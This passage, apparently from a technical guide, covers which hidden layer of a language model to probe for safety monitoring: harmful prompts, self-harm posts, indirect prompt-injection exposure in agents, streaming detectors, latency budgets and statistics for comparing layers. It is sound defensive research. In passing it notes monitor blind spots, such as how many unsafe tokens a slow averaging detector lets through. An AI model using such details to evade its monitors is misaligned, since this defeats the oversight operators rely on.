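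The result for harmful prompts has another weakness. Sawtell and colleagues took the safe prompts from a collection of real conversations and the unsafe ones from a safety benchmark, so a classifier could have learned to tell the two collections apart by style. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a classifier already reached an F1 of 95% at layer 5 of 24, and layers 12 and 24 did no better, as we would expect if much of the task depended on vocabulary.

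The prompt-injection data came from a single collection, which avoids this problem. The middle layer's main advantage there was needing less training data. A classifier at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B matched GPT-4o's F1 of 92% after 55 examples, whereas one at the final layer needed 1,000. With all the training data, the gap between them was only one point. The exact counts depend on which examples the researchers sampled, but a difference this large would matter to a developer with a few dozen labelled attacks.

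### Self-harm posts and harmful requests

In the self-harm study, by contrast, detection accuracy peaked at or near the final layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained a linear probe on the last token at every layer of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 400 posts from the X-Sensitive dataset and 600 from SH-Detection, with equal numbers of self-harm and other posts. On X-Sensitive, the final layer was best in all four models, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. On SH-Detection, the best layer was the final or next-to-last one, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97.

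The paper summarises this by placing self-harm information in the final 3% to 7% of layers. These percentages describe the position of the best layers, not a gain in accuracy. They seem to come from counting layers from zero, which makes the final layer of a 16-layer model number 15, at 94% depth, and the final layer of a 34-layer model number 33, at 97%. Counted from one, as in the paper's own results, the best layers are at 96% to 100%.

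Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros give the scores of the other layers only as curves, so it is less clear how much an operator would lose by choosing a middle layer. The samples are also small. On X-Sensitive, the standard deviation across the five cross-validation folds was as high as 0.05, larger than most of the gaps in the table. The consistency across four models is better evidence for late layers than any single score.

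The study also shows why each layer needs its own probe. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the directions that separate self-harm posts from other posts at different layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Neighbouring layers had an average similarity of 0.76 to 0.92. The average between the first and last thirds of the network was only 0.14 to 0.38, so weights trained at an early layer would be nearly useless at a late one.

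Han and colleagues studied how a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, responds to harmful requests. They trained small neural networks on the last input token, one at each depth they tested. The request probe, the compliance probe, their product and the direct probe all improved with depth, and probes in the last few layers had an F1 above 85%. They conclude that deeper layers are best when the monitor has to decide before the model produces any output. They also fit a curve relating F1 to the amount of computation, but the curve can only rise, so it can't show a small decline at the end.

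We would expect the compliance probe to peak in a late layer at a token just before the reply begins. The request probe's improvement with depth is more surprising, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the reply. This improvement is the best evidence that late layers can be useful for more than predicting what the model will do next.

### Harmful prompts with two measures of uncertainty

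Nikolenko and colleagues found both patterns in one model. They applied the logit lens at eight depths to get the model's provisional next-token prediction after each token of a prompt. They then calculated the entropy of each prediction's probabilities over the vocabulary, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They summarised the resulting series of values using static features, such as the average, which describe how uncertain the model is overall, and trend features, which describe how its uncertainty changes along the prompt.

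Suppose the entropies for a five-token prompt are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. The average is 3.7, and the entropy falls in three of the four steps, which gives a trend score of 0.75. In the reverse order, the average is still 3.7, but the entropy falls in only one step, so the trend score is 0.25. The average and the trend score therefore contain different information, although they come from the same hidden states.

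In Llama-3.1-8B, the trend score separated harmful from ordinary prompts best at layer 26, with an AUROC of 0.947, and fell to 0.865 at the final layer, layer 31. The AUROC for average entropy rose from 0.663 at layer 22 to 0.912 at layer 31. Qwen3-8B was similar, although its trend score dropped by less than two points at the end. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that trend features are strongest at roughly 50% to 85% depth and average entropy at the final layer. Gemma-7b is an exception for average entropy, which was most informative near the middle.

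The middle-layer peak is also less distinct than the summary suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trend score already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4, so the curve is closer to a plateau with a drop at the end. The highest entropy in the prompt, another static feature, reached 0.930 at layer 0. Strong results at such early layers suggest that the features partly measure simple properties of the prompts, such as length or wording. The researchers leave comparisons with measures of these simple properties to future work.

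A control test by Nikolenko and colleagues supports this suspicion. When they replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones on sensitive topics, such as a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief, the trend score's average AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B dropped to about 0.35, meaning that the harmless prompts generally scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They present the method as a way to study models, and it would make a poor detector for a service that receives many such requests. The method is still useful evidence about depth because it shows that the best layer can change when the prompts and the model stay the same.

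### Why the studies disagree

The best layer can vary within a single model, so differences between models can't fully explain the variation. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jiao and Anderson's procedure chose the exact middle of the network, whereas Han and colleagues' probes improved up to the final layer. On Gemma-3-4B, the best layer was about 80% of the way through the network for false answers and the final layer for self-harm posts. Model size doesn't explain the variation either, since detection in the smallest model in the table, with half a billion parameters, worked best at the middle layer.

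Han and colleagues' experiment most directly tests whether the label affects where accuracy peaks, because they changed the label while keeping the model, token and probe type the same. The request probe and the compliance probe both improved with depth, so the label alone doesn't explain the late peak. However, the request probe may peak late partly because it detects signs that the model is about to refuse. A developer could check this by scoring the request probe only on harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. If the late layers lost their advantage, the refusals would be the likely cause of the late peak.

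**Pooling.** The studies of self-harm and harmful requests both used only the last token, and both got their best results from late layers. This would make sense if attention kept adding relevant information to that token until the end. But Jiao and Anderson also used only the last token for their matched pairs, and rank accuracy peaked in intermediate layers. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the last token beat the mean and the maximum by 1.1 to 2.3 points of AUROC, but they compared pooling methods only at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, so their result doesn't show whether pooling moves the peak.

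**Type of probe.** More flexible probes aren't reliably most accurate at one depth. A linear probe peaked in the middle layers for agent records and at the end for self-harm posts. Among non-linear probes, a small transformer peaked in the middle for false answers, and a simpler neural network did best at the end for harmful requests.

The best layer can depend on how a probe gets its weights, though. On SH-Detection, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also scored posts along the average difference between the two classes, without training a classifier. They measured separation by Cohen's d, the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the typical spread within a class. In Llama 3.2-3B, d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 of 28 and was 2.08 at layer 27, where the trained probe did best. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative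 normal distribution. This gives about 0.94 at layer 14 and 0.93 at layer 27, compared with 0.97 for the trained probe. The average difference separates the classes slightly better at the middle layer, but the trained probe can use other features that become available in later layers.

In Gemma-3-4B, the choice of method mattered far more. The average difference had a d of 1.18 at the final layer (an AUROC of about 0.80 under the same assumption), while the trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.97. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that this model spreads the self-harm signal over many directions. A developer who compared layers using only the average difference could therefore choose the wrong layer for a trained probe.

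**Scaling.** The self-harm study used the same regularisation at every layer and did not normalise the hidden states. The training minimises

C × (total prediction loss) + ½‖w‖²

where C was always 1 and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose the states at a late layer are ten times as long as those at an early one and otherwise identical. The late probe can make the same predictions with weights one tenth the size, so its penalty is one hundredth as large. Hidden states usually do get longer with depth, so the comparison changes the effective regularisation along with the layer. This could help the late probes by letting them fit better, or hurt them by letting them overfit. Jiao and Anderson avoided the problem by standardising the states and tuning the penalty. Sawtell and colleagues also kept the penalty fixed, and their best layers were in the middle, so scaling is at most part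 of the explanation.

Studies may disagree partly because they report the position of a peak that barely stands out. If layers 22 to 36 all score within two points of each other, a little noise can move the best layer from 61% depth to 100%, and two studies could report opposite conclusions from nearly the same curve. This explanation is plausible for agent records and harmful prompts, where the measured gaps are that small. It is less convincing for self-harm posts, where late layers scored highest in every model and on both datasets.

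Fine-tuning has the clearest effect on which layer is best to read. Jiao and Anderson trained the whole of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to label the same agent records, then repeated their search for the best probe. The chosen layer moved from layer 22 to layer 33 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and from layer 16 to layer 32 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The records, labels and selection procedure stayed the same, so the training must have caused the shift. Alain and Bengio's work on image networks would lead us to expect this.

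The shift to later layers doesn't occur in every model trained for safety. In Sawtell and colleagues' tests, the best layer for detecting harmful prompts was 7 of 16 in Llama Guard 3 1B and 12 of 32 in Llama Guard 3 8B. In each model, that layer scored two points higher than the final layer. Meta had trained these guard models on other data, with its own definition of unsafe text. A developer can therefore expect a late peak when the model and the probe are trained with the same labels, but not necessarily when a guard model was built for a different policy.

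## How much time each layer leaves before the output

A probe on a later layer gives its result later, so a developer whose most accurate probe is at layer 36 might still choose layer 22 to leave more time to act. How much the extra time helps depends on what the operator does with the result, and it makes almost no difference for the most common response, withholding the answer.

### The final layer finishes before the next token

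In a hypothetical model with 36 layers that each take 0.5 ms, one pass takes 18 ms. Layer 22 finishes after 11 ms, so a probe there gets its input 7 ms before a probe at the final layer. This example assumes that prefill, the pass over the prompt, takes as long as generating one token. Prefill takes longer on a long prompt, which increases the 7 ms lead but leaves it at 39% of the pass.

After layer 36, the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the model still has to score the vocabulary and select a token, which the server then converts to text and sends. Scoring takes 2,560 multiplications, one for each number in the hidden state, for each of the 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 388 million in total. A linear probe on the same state takes 2,560. The server can therefore get the probe's result before the model selects the next token, and send nothing if the result is above the threshold.

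Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, rely on this order of events. Their probes combine hidden states from every layer, including the last, so they can't produce a label until the pass is finished. The software around the model can still stop an unsafe request before the user receives any tokens, then send a standard refusal or have the same model write one.

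SafeSwitch, which pushes a model towards refusing when it predicts a harmful answer, doesn't need an early reading either. Its correction changes the scoring matrix, which the model uses only after the last layer. Because the correction doesn't change the layers themselves, the server can keep everything it has already computed for the prompt, as Han and colleagues point out.

### When an earlier layer helps

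An earlier reading is useful if the operator wants to change a later layer in the same pass. Suppose a system adds a correction to the hidden states at layer 30 whenever a probe detects a harmful request. Layer 30 starts 14.5 ms into the pass, so the probe and the decision must be finished by then.

Steering can still use a late probe if the server reruns some layers. The server could save the output of layer 29, wait for the result of a final-layer probe, and run layers 30 to 36 again with the correction if the probe raises an alarm. The second run takes 3.5 ms, so if 1% of prompts need it, it adds an average of 0.035 ms per prompt. Saving one layer's output for Qwen3-4B takes about 5 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 10 megabytes for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. An operator should therefore compare the early probe with a more accurate late probe plus an occasional second run.

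The operator can also use an early reading to stop processing a request it is going to block. Stopping at layer 22 skips 14 of the 36 layers, or 39% of the prefill computation for that request. If the operator blocks 1% of prompts, and those prompts are of average length, this avoids 0.39% of all prefill computation. During an attack in which 30% of prompts were harmful, it would avoid about 12%.

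Blocking a request saves time mainly because the model doesn't generate the answer, and a probe at any layer makes this possible. In the hypothetical model, a 300-token answer takes 5.4 seconds to generate. Stopping at layer 22 instead of layer 36 saves another 7 ms. This extra saving could be smaller in practice, because servers usually process several requests together, and the other requests still need layers 23 to 36.

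The saving is much larger when the probe sits on a separate monitoring model. Nothing uses the layers above the probe, so the developer can delete them, which reduces memory use and saves computation on every request, harmful or not. Jiao and Anderson propose cutting Qwen3-4B off after layer 22 for TACIT, their monitor for agent records. They expect a 39% saving in computation based on the layer count, but this is not a measured result. A linear probe at layer 22 loses no accuracy from the cut, and the macro-F1 of their multi-layer readout falls only from 86.2 to 85.3.

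A monitor that has to prevent an agent from making an unauthorised payment must finish before the software executes the payment request. The software can hold the request for as long as the operator allows, so the number of layers matters only if the monitor's running time would noticeably slow the agent down.

### Waiting for part of the answer

Choosing between layers changes the timing by a few milliseconds. Waiting for the model to write part of its answer costs a full pass per token, so in the invented model three tokens take 54 ms. Han and colleagues put both choices on one scale, with a full pass as the unit:

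T = i + l/L

Here l is the layer, L is the number of layers, and i is the token's position, counted from 0 at the last token of the prompt. At that token, layer 16 of 32 has T = 0.5 and the final layer has T = 1. At the third token of the answer, the final layer has T = 4. Multiplying T by 18 ms gives the time in the invented model. T is a poor measure of computation because prefill on a 200-token prompt counts as one unit, even though it needs about 200 times as many operations as a pass for one new token.

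Han and colleagues then fitted a curve to the F1 of their combined request and compliance probes:

F1 = U − A / 2^(T/B)

F1 approaches a ceiling, U, as computation increases. It is A below the ceiling at T = 0, and the gap halves each time T increases by B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted values are U = 90.68, A = 1.3198 and B = 0.1946. The curve explains at least 95% of the variance in each of the four models tested.

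These coefficients don't work if i = 0 is the last prompt token. They would give an F1 of 89.4 at T = 0, before the first layer has run. At that point the probe's only input would be the embedding of the last token, which in a chat model is usually the same formatting marker for every prompt. The curve would also pass 90 well before the middle of the network, but Han and colleagues attribute an F1 above 90% to letting the model write three tokens.

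The values make sense if T is 0 at the end of prefill, which amounts to subtracting 1 from the formula and gives the earlier layers negative values. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 is then 82.8 halfway through the prompt pass and 89.4 at its final layer. The second number agrees with another result in the paper. A single probe trained directly on harmful answers had an F1 of 85.4 at the final layer, and the combined probes were at least four points better. The agreement is good evidence for this way of counting, though not proof. With it, the fitted curves give these F1 scores:

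| Model | Middle layer, end of prompt | Final layer, end of prompt | Final layer, one token later | Final layer, three tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 86.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 85.2 | 87.8 | 90.0 | 90.8 |

Han and colleagues wait three tokens with every model because this gives nearly the best F1 with an acceptable delay in all of them. According to the fitted curves, only Ministral-8B gains much from the second and third tokens. Llama-3.1-8B gets almost all its improvement from the first, and the other two models gain less than 0.1 points from waiting at all. The formula behind the curves assumes that each token adds less than the one before, so a developer should check the individual scores before relying on the curves. But one token could well be enough for someone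 who uses a single model, and the delay would be 18 ms instead of 54.

Waiting helps the compliance probe but harms the request probe, so the server should run the request probe at the end of the prompt, store its score, and multiply it by the compliance score once that is available.

This order also lets the server skip the wait for most harmless prompts. The combined score is the product of the two probes' probabilities, so it can't be larger than either one. If the request probe gives 0.3, the combined score can't exceed SafeSwitch's threshold of 0.5, whatever the compliance probe gives later. The server therefore needs to hold back the first tokens only when the request score is above 0.5, and can send the answer immediately otherwise. If 5% of prompts scored above 0.5, the average delay would be 2.7 ms. When the combined score exceeds the threshold, the server can discard the held tokens,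 return to the stored final state of the prompt, and select a new first token with the corrected scoring matrix.

### Detecting harm as the answer appears

The first three tokens of an answer can show whether a model has started to comply, but an answer can begin harmlessly and turn dangerous a page later. A streaming detector, such as HaloGuard 2.0, rescores the text after every new token.

The model computes a new token's hidden state only in the pass after it selects the token, when it reads the token back to predict the next one. So a server that sends each token immediately can use the probe's result to block the following token, but not the one the probe has just scored. To check a token before sending it, the server has to wait 11 ms for layer 22 or 18 ms for layer 36. Every token then arrives later by the same amount, but generation doesn't slow down, because the model has to run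 the next pass anyway.

A developer can also make a streaming detector from a classifier trained on complete texts. SIREN is a classifier that combines hidden states from many layers, and Jiao and colleagues adapt it to streaming by averaging over the tokens the model has written so far. The server only has to update a running sum and a count with each token.

Suppose an answer is harmless up to token 100, the unsafe passage runs from token 101 to token 160, and the detector raises an alarm at token 150. The alarm is 50 tokens late if measured from the start of the passage, but 10 tokens early if measured from the end, even though the user has already read most of the passage.

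Jiao and colleagues follow the evaluation in the Qwen Team's report on Qwen3Guard and call a detection "timely" if the score at the end of the unsafe passage is high enough. A "grace period" then allows up to 256 more tokens, which would take 4.6 seconds in the invented model. By this measure, SIREN caught more harmful examples than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard at every position tested. An operator can't tell from this result how much unsafe text a user would have seen before the alarm.

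Measuring the delay from the end of the passage is more reasonable for the texts in that test, which include reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their answer. If the operator hides this working from the user, an alarm raised after an unsafe passage ends can still come before the answer. For text that appears on the screen immediately, operators need the delay from the start of the passage, for example as the share of unsafe passages that the detector catches within 10 tokens of their first word.

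How a detector combines token scores can affect the delay before an alarm far more than its layer does. Suppose a linear probe scores harmless tokens −1 and harmful tokens +3, before the sigmoid, and raises an alarm when the average is above zero. After 100 harmless tokens, a running average over the whole answer becomes positive after 34 harmful tokens. After 400 harmless tokens, it takes 134. An average over only the last 20 tokens takes six in either case. In the shorter answer, switching to the 20-token average brings the alarm forward by 28 tokens, or about half a second, compared with 7 ms for moving the probe from layer 36 to layer 22.

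Averaging over fewer tokens causes more false alarms, because a few odd tokens can push the score over the threshold. A streaming detector also checks the score at every token, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of doing so, about 5% of harmless 500-token answers would trigger one. The true figure would probably be lower because neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, but an operator still has to measure false alarms per answer rather than per token.

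An operator can offset part of the detection delay by holding text back briefly before sending it. If the server always holds back the latest 10 tokens, the user waits an extra 180 ms at the start and then receives the answer at normal speed. A detector that reacts within 10 tokens of the start of an unsafe passage can then block the whole passage. A detector that needs 34 tokens would let about the first 24 through.

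### Measured latency

Meyoyan and Del Corro timed their probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 28 layers. They ran 2,000 prompts of up to 512 tokens from the ToxicChat dataset, one at a time, and had the model produce a single token for each. For comparison, they ran three separate safety classifiers that had to finish before the serving model started:

| Set-up | Average time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
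|---|---|---|
| Serving model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a probe that learns a weight for each token and layer | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With a probe that has its own attention modules | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) first | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| WildGuard (7 billion) first | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) first | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

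The simpler probes add 3 to 5 ms, while the attention probe adds 14 ms. Dividing the serving model's 26.4 ms by its 28 layers gives at most 0.94 ms per layer, so the attention probe takes about as long as 15 layers. A developer who chose layer 17 to save time and then attached such a probe would lose all the time saved. All three probes read every layer, and a linear probe on one layer should be faster. Jiao and Anderson say TACIT's classifier takes under a millisecond once the hidden states are available.

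If the probe checks only the prompt, the extra 14 ms occurs once, which is negligible beside an answer that takes several seconds. If a streaming detector ran the same probe after every token, the total delay could become serious. That delay would depend on how much of the probe's work the server could reuse from one token to the next, which this experiment didn't test.

The figures for the separate classifiers are high partly because Meyoyan and Del Corro ran the two models one after the other. Subtracting the serving model's time leaves about 74 ms for WildGuard. With enough hardware, an operator could start both models together and hold back the first tokens until WildGuard finished, which would cut the total delay from 100 ms to about 74. Probes would still be faster and would save up to 16 GB of memory. The test also provides little evidence about delays in a busy service, where many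 prompts share the hardware and requests wait in a queue.

Jiao and Anderson's separate monitor took 40 ms per agent record. AgentDoG, a guard model of similar size that writes a two-token label, took 53 ms, and Qwen3Guard-4B, which writes 13.2 tokens on average, took 215 ms. The first token of a label comes from the pass over the record, and each further token needs another pass. Subtracting the monitor's 40 ms from each guard model's time gives roughly 13 to 14 ms per extra pass. This is only an estimate, because each guard model formats the record in its own way.

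If all of the monitor's 40 ms scaled with the number of layers, cutting it off after layer 22 would save about 16 ms, roughly the time it takes to generate one more label token. When developers replace a guard model that writes a long verdict with a probe on a separate model, most of the speed-up should therefore come from not writing the verdict, and a smaller part from removing layers.

Operation counts can give a different impression from these timings. Jiao and colleagues calculate that a guard model needs about four times as much computation as SIREN when it writes a four-token label. That would be right if the guard model reprocessed the whole prompt for each token, but they also assume that it stores its attention results. Each token after the first then takes about as much computation as one extra prompt token. On a 200-token prompt, the three later tokens would add less than 2% to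 the computation. These tokens add much more to the time, because the passes have to run one after another.

### Turning a deadline into a set of layers

To find which layers are fast enough, a developer needs the time per layer (t), the probe's running time (p), the time to act on the result (a) and the deadline (D), measured from the start of the pass. The action time includes getting the score from the GPU to the software that makes the decision. A layer l is permitted if

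l × t + p + a ≤ D

With t = 0.5 ms and one millisecond for p and a together, the invented model allows the following choices:

| Planned action | Deadline | Permitted layers |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the next token | 19 ms, including 1 ms after layer 36 | 1–36 |
| Change the hidden states at layer 30 | 14.5 ms, when layer 30 starts | 1–27 |
| Run a separate monitor of the same size within 12 ms | 12 ms | 1–22 |

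If selecting and sending a token takes at least a millisecond, the first deadline causes no delay. To wait for k tokens of the answer, the developer adds k full passes to the left side. Prefill and decoding need separate measurements of t because a pass over a long prompt takes longer than a pass for one token. The times should also come from the slowest requests the service must handle, such as the slowest 1% under normal load, because a probe that is fast enough on average will miss the deadline on some requests.

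The developer should choose the permitted layer that detects harm best at the intended false positive rate, even if it is the last one allowed. A probe on the serving model gains almost nothing by finishing before the deadline. On a separate monitor, every layer adds time and computation to every request, so a lower layer that is nearly as accurate can be the better choice.

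## How to compare layers on your own model

The deadline determines which layers are fast enough, and published results give only a rough first guess about which of those to use. Choosing among them requires a layer sweep on the developer's own model and data. Training the probes is relatively easy. Most mistakes come from the examples or from assuming that the highest-scoring layer is the best one.

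### The procedure

1. Fix the label and the moment of decision. Two studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return, and they label it differently. Jiao and Anderson call a record unsafe only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, give a positive label whenever the latest tool result contains an attack, so an agent that reads the attack and ignores it is a positive example for them and a negative one for Jiao and Anderson. The moment of decision determines which token to read. In Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' best probe was at layer 34 of 36 just before the model started to write (AUROC 0.976), and at layer 9 just after it had written a tool call (0.794).

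2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, for example 60%, 20% and 20%, and keep related examples together. Jiao and Anderson keep all records with the same scenario and user request on one side, and give every copy of a duplicated record the same assignment. Raw counts can hide how closely related examples are. One of Dong and colleagues' training sets has 25,271 examples from only eight combinations of task suite, attack and agent instructions, so a random split would fill the validation set with near-copies of the training data. Each source and topic should also supply both harmful and harmless examples, or the probe can learn to recognise the topic.

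3. Store the hidden states at the permitted layers. Saving one pooled vector per layer is enough if the pooling method is fixed. *TRACE*, which pairs the layer it reads with a target four layers later, leaves out the last four layers because they have no such target.

4. Standardise each layer. For every number in the hidden state, subtract its mean over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether hidden states predict later events in a story, applies the training means and deviations unchanged to the validation and test data. It also sets the deviation to one for any number that never varies, which avoids dividing by zero.

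5. Train the same kind of probe at every layer, and tune the regularisation separately for each. Jiao and Anderson try six strengths. If the best one is at the end of the range, the developer should extend the range.

6. Score every layer on the validation data and choose one.

7. Refit the chosen probe on the training and validation data together. Refitting shifts the scores slightly, so the developer has to set the threshold again on harmless examples that the refit didn't use. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* skips this step, which gives up some training data but leaves the validated probe unchanged.

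8. Score the test set once. A developer who sees the result and then switches layers has turned the test set into a second validation set. Dong and colleagues picked each model's layer by its score on their held-out data, and they call the result a "descriptive maximum", meaning that it shows how strong the signal can be, not how well a selection procedure works. For deployment, they recommend choosing the layer on a small separate set of labelled attacks.

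Only the scaling, the probe's weights, the chosen regularisation strength and the threshold should differ between layers. Everything else should stay the same, including the examples, splits, token position, pooling, probe type and range of regularisation strengths.

Poorly chosen training settings can affect a probe's performance more than the choice of layer does. Dong and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for probes at three layers of Qwen3-8B, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.970. That range is wider than most gaps between the best and final layers in published sweeps. Changing the number of passes over the training data also changed which layer was best in some of their eight models.

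The sweep should use the probe that the developer intends to deploy. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method that needs less compute, the average difference between the two classes on mean-pooled states. They then trained several kinds of probe at the chosen layer. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), this method picked layer 19 of 32. But the best sycophancy detector read only the last token, and the two mean-pooled probes performed worst. A sweep with last-token probes might have picked a different layer. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that their method favours the average difference.

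### What a coarse sweep saves

A coarse sweep tests every fourth layer, for example 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 36. This reduces storage and probe training, but not the language model's computation, because a single pass already produces the hidden states at every layer.

For a linear probe with fixed pooling, sweeping only some of the layers saves little. In Qwen3-4B, storing one pooled vector per layer for 10,000 texts takes 1.8 GB at 16-bit precision for all 36 layers. With six regularisation strengths and four validation folds, sweeping all 36 layers requires 864 small fits, and sweeping nine requires 216. A coarse sweep becomes worthwhile for a probe that learns its own pooling, because such a probe needs the states of all the tokens. If the texts average 500 tokens, those states take about 920 GB for 36 layers and 230 GB for nine.

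Probing fewer layers makes it harder to tell at what depth a signal appears. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models, which limited their resolution to about 8% of depth, so they did not treat an apparent shift in where a signal starts to rise as a finding. Probing every fourth layer of a 36-layer model gives steps of 11%.

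After the coarse sweep, the developer can train probes at the layers near the best one. If layer 20 scores highest, the second round covers layers 17 to 19 and 21 to 23, for a total of 15 layers instead of 36. This works when accuracy changes gradually with depth. Dong and colleagues found broad plateaus in some models and narrower regions in others. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer was the second of 32, which a sweep starting at layer 4 would skip. Adding layer 1 or 2 to the coarse sweep takes almost no extra compute.

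### Whether a gap is larger than the noise

Suppose a developer tests two probes, one on layer 22 and one on layer 36, on the same 1,000 validation examples. The probes disagree on 101 of them. The layer 22 probe is right on 60 of these and the layer 36 probe on the other 41, so the layer 22 probe leads by 19 examples, or 1.9 percentage points of accuracy.

The 899 examples on which the probes agree don't favour either layer. If the layers were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and McNemar's test measures how unusual a split of 60 to 41 would be:

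z = (60 − 41) / √(60 + 41) = 1.89

A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 3.9 points, so layer 22 could be clearly better or no better at all. The developer would need about 2,200 examples to detect a true gap of this size four times out of five.

Testing both layers on the same examples makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the gap is 1.0 point here. It would have been 1.8 points if the developer had tested each layer on a different set of 1,000 examples, with accuracies near 80%.

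McNemar's test applies to accuracy. For macro-F1 or AUROC, the developer can use a paired bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the evaluation set with replacement, computes both layers' scores on each sample, and measures how much the difference varies. Jiao and Anderson use 2,000 resamples to compare systems. If some examples are related, the bootstrap should draw them as a group, because ten versions of one prompt provide less evidence than ten separate prompts.

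### The best of 36 scores is too high

The p-value of 0.06 is valid only if the developer picked layers 22 and 36 before seeing any scores. Usually, though, the developer picked layer 22 because it had the highest score.

Suppose all 36 layers have a true accuracy of 80%. On 1,000 examples, the standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. The highest of 36 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.12 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring layer would therefore appear about 82.7% accurate, which is 2.7 points above its true accuracy.

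In practice, the excess is smaller because probes at different layers often make the same mistakes. Two independent probes with 80% accuracy would disagree on 32% of examples, but the probes at layers 22 and 36 disagreed on only 10.1%. If every pair of layers disagreed that often, the errors would have a correlation of 0.68 and the excess would drop to 2.7 × √(1 − 0.68), or about 1.5 points. The best-scoring layer would then beat the final layer by that much on average even if all the layers were equally good. The observed gap of 1.9 points is only slightly larger, so it is much weaker evidence than it would seem from the p-value.

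Acharya and colleagues measured this excess on real probes for spelling tasks, such as predicting the last letter of a word, with 800 examples per task. They divided the examples into three folds, chose the layer for each fold using only the other two, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best layer. The best layer's accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the task. A developer without enough data for a separate test set can use the same method to get a fairer estimate.

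Four times as many validation examples would halve the excess. Testing fewer layers helps less, since the excess in the example would still be 1.9 points with nine independent layers. The number of candidates grows quickly when a developer tries several pooling methods or training sets. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) combined six training sets with 80 layers, which gave 480 probes to choose from.

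### Choosing the middle of a plateau

Suppose layers 18 to 25 all have validation accuracies between 80.2% and 80.9%. Layer 31 has 81.2%, but layers 30 and 32 have 79.0% and 79.3%. The hidden state after layer 31 is the state after layer 30 plus one update, so a two-point gain that disappears one layer later is more likely to be luck than a real advantage.

A simple rule is to keep every layer within one standard error of the best, find the longest run of neighbouring layers among them, and choose the middle of that run. With a standard error of 1.0 point, the run is layers 18 to 25 and the choice is layer 21 or 22. The expected loss is small even if layer 31 really is the best, and a middle layer is less likely to do badly if new data shifts the curve slightly in either direction.

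Several researchers instead choose the earliest layer with the highest score. In Bajwa and Poesio's sweep for deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, a plateau centred on layers 15 and 16. They chose layer 12 because the AUROC was exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. Choosing the earliest layer makes sense on a separate monitoring model, but on the serving model it puts the probe near the edge of the plateau for no benefit.

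Scores this close to 1 also mean that the validation data is too easy to show how the layers rank. More examples of the same kind won't help much. The developer needs harder ones, such as harmless requests that sound harmful.

Repeating the sweep with different random splits is a useful check. The best layer may change between splits, as long as the chosen layer always scores close to it. *TRACE* repeated the sweep with three random seeds for two of its three models, and each chosen layer's average was within 0.25 points of the best.

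### Comparing layers at the planned false positive rate

AUROC covers every threshold, so it can favour the wrong layer for a strict one. Suppose harmless texts have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both layer 16 and layer 28. Harmful texts have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 at layer 16, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 at layer 28. If the scores follow bell curves, the results are:

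| | Layer 16 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 57% | 63% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 28% | 48% |

Layer 16 is better by AUROC, but layer 28 catches far more harmful texts at a strict threshold. The developer should set each layer's threshold to give the planned false positive rate, then compare recall.

Estimating a low false positive rate takes many harmless examples. If the rate is 1%, 1,000 harmless texts give about ten false positives, and with a count of ten the true rate could be anywhere from half to nearly twice the estimate. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes 10,000 texts. Harmless texts are usually easy to collect from ordinary traffic, so the validation set can contain many more of them than harmful ones.

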